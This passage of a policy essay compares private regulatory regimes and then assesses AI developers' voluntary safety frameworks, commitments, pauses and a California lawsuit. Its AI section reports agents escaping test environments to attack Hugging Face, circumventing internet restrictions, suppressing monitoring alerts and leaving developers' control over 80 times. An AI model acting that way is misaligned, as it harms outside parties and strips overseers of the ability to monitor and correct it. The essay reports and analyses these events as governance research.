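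The Deforestation Regulation faces the same problem even if every importer obeys it. Suppose 80% of a country's beef comes from land cleared before 2021, and the EU buys 10% of the total. Exporters can fill every European order from the older ranches and sell the rest at home or in Asia. Europe's imports would be deforestation-free even if no rancher changed his plans. The law should have more influence over cocoa, because Europe buys about half of the world's traded beans and exporters could not easily sell that much elsewhere.

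## Conditions under which private rules changed conduct

A law on timber or gold loses much of its effect when sellers can find less demanding buyers. Private rules can be even easier to escape, because a company can leave the scheme or switch to a rival label. Ease of exit is one of several features that might explain why some regimes changed conduct and others didn't. The table lists the Bangladesh Accord and Alliance separately from ordinary labor codes because they worked so differently.

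| | FSC | Kimberley Process | Equator Principles | Brands' labor codes | Accord and Alliance | Credit ratings | ICANN | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Companies, NGOs, social groups | Governments | Banks | Brands | Brands, with unions in the Accord | Each agency | Board, industry and user groups | Chemical companies | Nuclear operators |
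| Who checks | Certifiers | Governments, visiting peers | Banks, consultants | Audit firms | Engineers | Agency analysts | ICANN staff | Members, later also auditors | Staff and peers |
| Who pays the checker | Forest company | Governments | Bank or borrower | Brand or factory | Brands jointly | Usually the borrower | Name sellers, through fees | Member company | Operators jointly |
| Penalty | Loss of label | Loss of diamond trade | None for banks | Fewer orders | Shared boycott | Costlier borrowing | Loss of contract | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Peer pressure, insurance |
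| Ease of exit | Easy | Hard | Easy | Easy for brands | Possible at renewal | Easy to switch agency | Very hard | Easy | Hard |
| State backing | Some weight under timber laws | National laws | Little | Labor law, often unenforced | Labor law, courts for Accord awards | Capital rules use ratings | US oversight until 2016 | Lighter inspections | Regulator can close plants |
| Best evidence of an additional effect | Less clearing in Brazil, none detected in Mexico or Peru | None that separates it from the peace | Loan terms at four banks | Better compliance at Gap suppliers facing lost orders | Randomized trial of safety committees | Higher S&P grades once issuers paid | Faster suspensions, cause uncertain | Fewer accidents early on, size uncertain | Fewer shutdowns, no comparison group |

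With only nine regimes and six features, the table offers some support for almost any theory. ICANN and INPO, for example, are both hard to leave and developed with government backing. The Kimberley Process is also hard to leave and is backed by national laws, but nobody has shown that it kept a rebel army out of the mines. The bottom row also reflects how easy each regime is to study, so a blank result there does not always mean the regime is weak.

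### Clubs that keep out shirkers

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat a voluntary program as a club. Members pay to do more than the law requires, and in return they share a good reputation that outsiders can't use. A member can save money by enjoying the reputation without doing the work. If enough members do this, the public stops trusting the club's name, and the honest members lose what they paid for. Potoski and Prakash therefore expect a club to need outside audits, published results and penalties to keep shirkers out.

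Responsible Care's early record on pollution fits this account, since nobody policed its members and the program did not reduce their emissions. But it may have reduced accidents even without policing, and outside audits later made no detectable difference to emissions or accidents. INPO fits even less well, because every American nuclear operator belongs and it keeps its grades secret, so members can't use them to impress the public.

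In a 2005 study of more than 3,700 American facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved compliance with environmental law, even after accounting for which facilities chose to join. This supports voluntary programs, but it doesn't show that exclusion was the reason. ISO 14001 requires outside audits but doesn't require companies to publish the results, so its safeguards against shirking are fairly weak by the standard of their own theory.

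### Powerful buyers with brands to protect

Mayer and Gereffi, in *Regulation and Economic Globalization*, expect private rules to work best when a large buyer has power over smaller suppliers, consumers know its brand, campaigners can mobilize people against it, and the rules suit its commercial interests. These conditions work together. Cargill and ADM have enormous power over farmers, but few shoppers know their names, so they face little pressure to use it. Home Depot and Lowe's had both power over suppliers and well-known brands, and their major suppliers adopted FSC standards after the two retailers recognized those standards.

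Campaigners also need a subject that moves people. Concern about dolphins dying in tuna nets led to a label that large retailers adopted, while fish with less public appeal got far less protection.

Mayer and Gereffi offer these examples to make their hypotheses plausible and do not claim to have tested them. Most of the examples show companies adopting rules, which is easier than following them. The best evidence of changed conduct comes from Indonesia in the 1990s, where campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok raised wages at targeted plants. Nike's own auditing program fits the hypotheses less well, because monitoring alone achieved little even though Nike had a famous brand and had faced years of hostile publicity. Mayer and Gereffi partly anticipate this problem by citing Locke's observation that a single brand often accounts for only a small fraction of a clothing supplier's business.

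Private rules are easiest for companies to follow when they serve commercial interests, but those rules may also change conduct the least. Walmart's switch to LED lighting in its stores, for example, helps the environment and saves money in the long run. Because of the savings, Walmart might have switched without any rule, so the rule's additional effect could be close to zero.

### The threat of a law

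Virginia Haufler, another political scientist, expects industries to regulate themselves when they face a high risk of government regulation. Her other conditions include activist pressure, valuable reputations, limited competition and companies that already share information with one another. She thinks these conditions rarely all occur together.

The threat of government regulation explains why companies write rules better than it explains whether they keep them. ICANN's 2024 rules on phishing fit fairly well, because registries and registrars accepted them under growing government pressure and then responded to reports faster. Responsible Care does not fit, because membership didn't reduce pollution even though few industries have faced a more serious threat of new laws than chemical companies did after Bhopal. The Accord is also a poor fit, because it changed conduct even though the brands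 that signed it in 2013 had little reason to fear that their home governments would soon make them liable for a factory in Dhaka.

The threat of legislation may also undermine itself, because if a program convinces legislators that they needn't act, its members lose one of their reasons to follow it. This problem doesn't arise when a regulator already has power, as the NRC could close Peach Bottom whether or not INPO had a good program. Haufler's theory is about laws that might be passed, but the nuclear case suggests that a law already in force may matter more.

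### Mixing states, companies and NGOs

Alongside their triangle of states, companies and NGOs, Abbott and Snidal argue that a regulator has to be independent, represent the people affected, understand the industry and have the capacity to act. Companies understand their own factories but aren't independent, NGOs are more independent but can't run a factory, and a state's power mostly ends at its border. A scheme that combines them should therefore do better than one run by companies alone. Mixed schemes have become common. Thrall (2021) reports that more than 400 public-private initiatives were created in about twenty years.

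The Accord supports the argument, since it combined brands' buying power with unions' knowledge of the workplace and let courts enforce arbitrators' decisions. The Kimberley Process is a counterexample, because any single government can block a decision even though governments, companies and NGOs all take part. Veto power therefore seems to matter more than broad participation.

Schleifer, Fiorini and Auld's *Transparency in transnational governance* examined what 113 voluntary sustainability programs disclosed. It separated "shallow" disclosure, such as publishing a complaints procedure, from "deep" disclosure, such as publishing what happened to actual complaints. Fifty-four programs made no deep disclosures, and only two made them in all four areas examined: governing decisions, standard-setting, audits and disputes.

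Programs with public bodies in their governance disclosed more. NGO participation made no statistically detectable difference, which is surprising because people often defend these programs by citing the NGOs on their boards. Disclosure was also lower where many programs operated in the same field, perhaps because a program that reveals too much can lose members to a rival. These are correlations at one moment, and Schleifer and colleagues didn't measure whether the programs that disclosed more also changed conduct.

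### Domestic law and politics

Tim Bartley's *Rules without Rights* examines what private certification achieved in Indonesia and China, following the FSC forestry standard and the SA8000 labor standard from the 1990s to the early 2010s. According to Quack's (2019) review in *Transnational Governance*, Bartley found some gains in sustainability and in health and safety, but little evidence that certification helped villagers secure land or workers organize. He found that forestry certification did better overall than labor certification.

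Bartley's explanation is that forest concessions and clothing factories already operate under national laws and local politics, which typically prevail when they clash with a private standard. An FSC auditor can ask a company to respect indigenous land claims, but the government decides who holds the land. Indonesia's greater openness made the standards harder for companies to put into practice, because communities and unions could contest what they did, but Bartley thinks this may lead to more real change. In China, managers could install the required systems more easily, but could also more easily keep them for show.

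The Congo Basin fits this account because a legally required management plan was associated with much lower forest loss there, and certification had no detectable additional effect. The account does not explain Bangladesh's safety committees well, since the law requiring them had little effect until foreign buyers enforced it.

Quack thinks Bartley overgeneralizes. Other studies have found governments adapting their own rules to private standards, so each can influence the other. She also questions his assumption that legal rights and penalties are the best way to secure compliance, since companies and officials may lack the skills to comply.

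Bartley found that auditors demand more where regulators are strong, whereas Rana and Sills argued from Brazilian evidence that forest certification helps most where the state is weak. Both could be right if auditors are stricter in well-governed places but find less to fix there. But the results from Mexico and Peru give little support to Rana and Sills's argument.

### What reviews of many schemes found

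Studies that pool many schemes rely less on a few well-known cases. *Effects of certification schemes for agricultural production on socio-economic outcomes* (Oya, Schaefer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 43 quantitative and 136 qualitative studies of farm certification in low- and middle-income countries. Certified farmers got higher prices and earned more from their crops, but their total household income did not detectably rise. Hired workers did not gain either, and the estimated effect on wages, pooled from eight studies, was negative.

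Certification can raise a family's income from coffee without raising its household income by as much, because the family may spend more hours on coffee and fewer on other work, or pay more for labor and inspections. A scheme that reports only the price premium would miss this. Hired workers are often poorer than the farmers who employ them, and farmers may not pass the premium on to them.

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is the broadest attack on voluntary regimes. It covers 40 international initiatives in which companies set standards together with NGOs or other groups, including the FSC and the body behind SA8000. MSI Integrity, a research group that began at Harvard Law School, concluded that the "grand experiment has failed" as a way to protect human rights. It compared their written procedures and, for some questions, examined only a subset:

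| Feature | Count |
|---|---|
| Include affected people in the main governing body | 13% of those that disclose its members |
| List suspended or expelled members | 11 of 18 with power to discipline |
| Disclose specific outcomes of complaints | 7 of 27 with a complaints procedure |
| Directly measured effects on affected people in the previous five years | 5 of the 20 oldest |
| Recognize the need for responsible purchasing by brands | 2 of 8 prominent supply-chain initiatives |

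These are serious weaknesses, and the last row matches the problem of brands whose late orders make their own codes impossible to follow. But most of the counts describe how the initiatives work on paper, although MSI Integrity also interviewed 129 people in Cameroon and the Philippines at worksites or in communities that an initiative covered. An initiative's design doesn't by itself determine whether conduct changes. Members of a poorly designed one might still change their conduct if they feared campaigners. MSI Integrity's statement that there is little evidence of benefit is a fair reading of the research, but it doesn't show that there was no benefit. The sample has no banks, rating agencies or nuclear operators, so MSI Integrity's conclusions don't extend to them.

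ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, defended them in its *Response to MSI Integrity report* but agreed that they can't replace public regulation. It cited more than 700 studies of standards and similar market-based tools, and said the evidence shows benefits for small farmers' profits, biodiversity and tree cover. The number of studies is a weak argument because many such studies have no credible counterfactual. ISEAL's better point was that companies' own sourcing codes have less outside oversight and less public evidence to support them.

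Bennett Freeman, who helped lead four of the initiatives, argued in Harvard Law School's *Rethinking MSIs* that their founders meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act. He conceded flaws in all four, such as the lack of trade unions on the Fair Labor Association's board. He also noted that it is hard to prove an initiative prevented an abuse. The Ethical Trading Initiative, one of the 40, welcomed the scrutiny but cautioned that the MSI label covers very different organizations.

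### Whether private rules delay laws or prepare them

If both critics and defenders of voluntary regimes also want public regulation, it matters a great deal whether those regimes make it less likely. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a contest among companies, activists who can call a boycott, and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays regulation. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much of what the law would have required companies do in the meantime.

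Survey experiments show that a private program can reduce demand for a law. Malhotra and colleagues found this effect even for modest programs, and it was strongest when every company in the industry joined. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) surveyed 1,564 people in Switzerland around a national referendum on companies' conduct abroad. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Voluntary initiatives lowered that support, but only credible ones lowered it substantially.

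If the public responds only to credible programs, as one of the two experiments suggests, the programs that displace laws will tend to be those that do some good. If modest programs are enough, as the other suggests, companies can avoid a strict law by doing little. People may also be poor judges of credibility, since MSI Integrity had to read more than 1,500 pages of policies to assess 40 initiatives.

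The Swiss vote shows why small changes in opinion can matter but may not decide the outcome. In November 2020 a narrow majority of voters approved a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for some harm abroad. It failed because most cantons rejected it, and a milder law on reporting and due diligence took effect instead.

Private action can also increase support for a law, as Dana and Nadler found. Companies that already follow a rule may want it to bind their competitors. Mayer and Gereffi report that Walmart, H&M, Levi Strauss and other large buyers supported stronger labor rules in Bangladesh around 2010, including a large rise in the minimum wage. Brands that campaigners watch have an interest in raising costs for unbranded rivals that campaigners ignore.

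Several laws followed private rules. Timber laws came after forest labels, and American law covered most of Responsible Care within 14 years. This rules out the strongest version of the delay argument, that a voluntary regime permanently prevents legislation. It doesn't show that the private rules helped, because the laws might have come sooner without them. An evaluator could compare how long binding laws took to arrive in similar industries, some where nearly all companies joined a program and others where only some did. Without such a study, the evidence for delay is good on public attitudes but weak on legislation.

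### The conditions, ranked

The conditions below are listed from the best supported to the least. Experiments support the first ones, and the last few rest on one or two cases.

1. The assessor doesn't depend on the company it assesses. The randomized trial in Gujarat and S&P's switch to charging issuers both show that payment affects what assessors report, and factory audits point the same way. Only Gujarat shows that more honest reports also improved conduct, and there the regulator could cut off a plant's utilities.
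2. A breach costs the company something it can't easily replace. The safety committee trial in Bangladesh and the comparison of Gap suppliers that barely passed or failed an audit both support this. Both cases come from clothing factories, and the trial combined the threat of suspension with training.
3. The company controls the harm and knows how to reduce it. Well-managed factories accounted for nearly all the improvement in Bangladesh. Certified loggers seem to have changed how they cut trees more than they stopped outsiders from clearing land. The pattern appears in several regimes, but nobody has randomly assigned good management.
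4. Campaigners can damage a famous brand. The evidence on wages is good but comes from one country and three brands.
5. A law or regulator stands behind the private rule. This condition has the widest support, including the Congo Basin, Bangladesh and nuclear power. It ranks lower because no study has compared the same private rule with and without the state's backing.
6. Somebody publishes the names of companies that break the rules. This rests on one case, Cambodia's clothing factories. INPO's secret grades suggest that publicity isn't always necessary.
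7. Members suffer when another member fails. The contrast between nuclear power and chemicals supports this, but that is only two cases, and the nuclear one has no comparison group.
8. The people whom the rules protect can enforce them. The Accord is the only case, and the Alliance reported a similar repair rate without giving unions that power.

Two popular remedies, giving NGOs seats on a governing board and expelling weak members, are not on the list because there is no good evidence that either changes conduct by itself. NGO seats may well make a regime fairer. Few regimes have expelled weak members often enough for anyone to study the effect.

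## Whether AI developers have kept their own safety commitments

AI developers' safety frameworks met few of these conditions when the companies wrote them. Each developer tested its own models, chose any outside testers, could rewrite its rules and faced no set penalty for breaking them. One would expect companies in that position to keep the promises that were easy to keep and revise the more demanding ones, and until early 2026 they mostly did. The rest of 2026 is harder to explain. In February, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, but it later paused some of its training.

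### What a framework contains

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

In most frameworks, the developer picks a few kinds of severe harm, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. For each, it sets a threshold, such as a model that gives someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The developer then tests new models and has to add safeguards before releasing any that reach a threshold. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

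OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, while one rated "Critical" needs them during development too, because it could do serious harm before any customer uses it.

The developer also decides whether a model has reached a threshold. What counts as "real help" is a matter of judgment, and the people who judge it work for the company that wants to sell the model.

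### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, and support research on social risks and on major problems such as disease. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

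The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. This was the most demanding promise in the three sets, because it could require a company to give up a product.

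The third set came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, it asks each company for four layers of control:

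1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) points out that it names no common auditor and no standard way to test models. On legislation, the accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). None of its four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. The accord calls for more checking than the Seoul commitments did, but these omissions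 leave the checkers with less to enforce.

### What the scorecards measured

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

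Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper puts the average at 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports allow no more than 17%.)

Some of the high scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated images and audio, but half of them passed automatically because they made no such models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies describe what their products can do to attract customers, so the commitment probably had almost no additional effect on this reporting.

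The scores measure disclosure, which can understate or overstate what a company does. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret to deter theft would score zero for that protection. A company could also earn a point for a constructive step while doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Scoring also required a lot of judgment because of how the commitments were worded. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then settled the rest.

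The scores also cannot show what the promises caused, because the study has none from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while other signatories averaged 41%. That could be a selection effect, since the forum's members included the largest developers, which had more staff to write safety documents. The first seven companies to sign also outscored the next eight, by 69% to 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. An evaluator could still score signatories' and non-signatories' web pages from early 2023 and compare how much each group has changed since.

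Later scorecards used different criteria and were harsher. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded seven companies in July 2025. Anthropic's C+ was the best overall grade, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as humans. That December, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have reached only 52%. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index reported that average disclosure fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though it had changed its questions and the companies it covered.

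These results are consistent with OpenAI's 83%. Wang and colleagues tested companies against their own promises, so a company can score well by promising little. Stelling and colleagues tested them against what a good framework would contain.

Anthropic now publishes its own account, last updated in July 2026, of how it meets its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended something similar, but they also wanted outsiders to be able to verify such accounts.

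### Missed deadlines and revised promises

By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul had published a framework. Some of the 12 missed the deadline. xAI, for example, released only a draft in February 2025 and finished it that August.

Google had a safety framework but published the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. It explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but nobody had the authority to decide whether it had.

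The best example of a developer keeping a safety promise is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards its policy required. Some users complained that the filters blocked harmless questions about biology. But about a week before the release, Anthropic had made the promise somewhat easier to keep by narrowing the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered some employees who might steal the model's weights.

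OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to allow it to relax safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models it treated as High for cyber risk (Fortune, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Because OpenAI both wrote and interpreted the framework, it could adopt the reading that let it release the model.

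That same month, Anthropic made the largest change to any framework. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that a careful developer that pauses alone leaves the most advanced work to less careful ones. This is a serious argument, but it was just as true in 2023. By 2026 Anthropic's models were much closer to the point where the pledge might apply, and it had far more revenue to lose.

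### Pauses that nobody had promised

Developers nevertheless held back models or training at least six times in 2026.

| What the company did | When | What best explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back its Mythos model | February to June | Its own judgment about cyber risk |
| OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that lacked stronger controls | August | Its framework and the July attack |
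| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | August | The July attack |
| Anthropic paused some training for several weeks | Announced 31 August | Two incidents reported in July |
| OpenAI paused training again and shelved a release | September | A new incident and poor test results |
| Anthropic postponed training its next model | November to January | Security work, possibly also expected laws |

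Anthropic delayed Mythos because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company said at the time that its scaling policy had not required the delay, and no public incident or lawsuit forced it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

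OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that a safety framework affected a developer's conduct. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyber risk. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, and the company paused internal work that didn't meet its stronger controls. But OpenAI had learned less than three weeks earlier that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, so it might have imposed the same restrictions without a framework.

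On 4 August, soon after the attack, state attorneys general accused OpenAI of overlooking several warnings and noted that Hugging Face, not OpenAI, had detected the intrusion (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, so the timing doesn't show whether it was concerned about its models or about prosecutors. Anthropic's pause provides a little more evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that it followed two incidents involving Anthropic's own models, one of them with Mythos 5. Two rivals stopped some of their training within weeks of discovering similar behavior, which suggests that the incidents influenced them more than either company's safety framework did.

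In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

### Amodei's November essay

Anthropic's last delay is the hardest to attribute to an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow down, but that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks people can build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a personal assurance and, unlike the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, it sets no threshold.

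Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect its weights better and make its models follow their intended behavior more reliably. Anthropic would wait longer if the work was not finished by January. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) quotes Amodei as insisting that no security incident had caused the delay.

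Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps toward following a law that doesn't exist yet. He proposes that regulators require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company. Regulators could also block a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security research. The shorter wait suggests how much delay a developer will accept when its rivals accept none.

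Amodei argues that companies copy good practices because they compete for staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators fits this theory, though California was already investigating OpenAI when he made it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replies that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race toward more powerful AI, and that its safety practices are far from adequate.

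Tech Trenches raises a more basic objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see the new start date. But the post also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real: Anthropic disclosed it as a risk to investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits under securities law, so the disclosure is more credible than a blog post. California's lawsuit against OpenAI can't have caused the delay, because it was filed three weeks after the disclosure, although the state's investigation had been public since August.

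The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November. Postponing a future model, as Anthropic did, is cheaper than withdrawing one that customers already pay for.

### Letting outsiders in

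In September, Amodei (2026) argued in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that safety work needed time to catch up, and he promised to bring in outside evaluators. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he promised them a desk, a badge, a company computer and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees and publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not otherwise edit the findings, even if they were embarrassing. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

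Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators the same employee-level access. OpenAI named four outside assessors in November, and critics objected that the assessors had less access than Altman had promised. *AI #197* (2026), from the newsletter thezvi, credited OpenAI only with allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Amodei says Anthropic's evaluators have also begun work.

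An evaluator with good access who works inside a developer for months can see problems that a visiting auditor might miss, as INPO's inspectors missed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. But the evaluator still depends on the developer, whereas the Gujarat trial removed auditors' dependence on the companies they audited. Each developer chooses which evaluators to admit and whether to invite them back. It also decides which information is too sensitive to publish, so readers must trust that it hasn't used sensitivity as a reason to remove an unfavorable finding. As a simple check, evaluators could state how much the developer removed and whether they agreed.

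### How promises gained legal force

California was the first American state to require the frameworks by law, under SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

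SB 53 makes a company's safety framework binding but doesn't set how strict it must be, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change with its reasons. Like the French vigilance law, SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write modest plans. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, where it can make ambitious promises that aren't legally binding. In an early test of SB 53, the Midas Project filed a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's defense was that the wording of its framework was unclear. Vague wording was already a weakness in voluntary promises, and under SB 53 it also protects companies in court.

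The EU also combines voluntary and binding rules. Signatories to its code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to writing a safety framework, submitting it to the EU's AI Office and following it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is optional, but the AI Act requires every developer of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Following the code is a recognized way to show compliance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

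Older laws against deception may matter more. On 30 September 2026, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading business claims, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Under such laws, a developer could be liable for any misleading public assurance about safety, whether or not it appears in a framework.

The risk of being sued can also discourage caution. Amodei wants developers to agree on common limits on the pace of progress, and he acknowledges that they would need an exemption from antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A developer that pauses alone avoids that risk but may lose ground to its rivals.

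### California's case against OpenAI

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for documents at the end of September. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in environments they could not escape. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and argues that the company could have foreseen the cyberattack at issue because it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In the complaint, Bonta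 says OpenAI disclosed more than 80 occasions on which its agents got out of its control during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. In a case about broken safety policies, the unfair competition law has an advantage over SB 53 because it covers misleading statements of any kind, so the state doesn't have to prove that each one concerned the official framework.

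OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he says OpenAI has taken steps since July that include strengthening safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the state's claims.

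The fines may matter less than the other remedies the state seeks. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company tests its models, a power that no voluntary commitment has given an outsider.

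The case could also make developers less candid. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide to publish and promise less. That would help them against a deception claim, but not against the nuisance claim, which would apply even to a company that had never promised anything.

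## How frontier AI safety frameworks differ from the precedents

### Self-written rules and fast-changing models

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, whereas companies in most of the earlier regimes had to follow rules that others had at least helped to write. OpenAI, for example, wrote the policies that California accuses it of breaking. Forest companies vote on their standards alongside conservation groups, and a badly run nuclear plant could not lower INPO's standards for itself. An AI developer can relax its own threshold just as its models approach it, which counts heavily against the frameworks. A regime can draw on developers' superior knowledge of their models without letting each company set its own rules, as INPO did with insiders in the nuclear industry.

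AI models also change much faster than forests or reactors. An FSC certificate lasts five years. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that developers update their models almost weekly. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). By the time an auditor publishes a report, customers may be using a different model.

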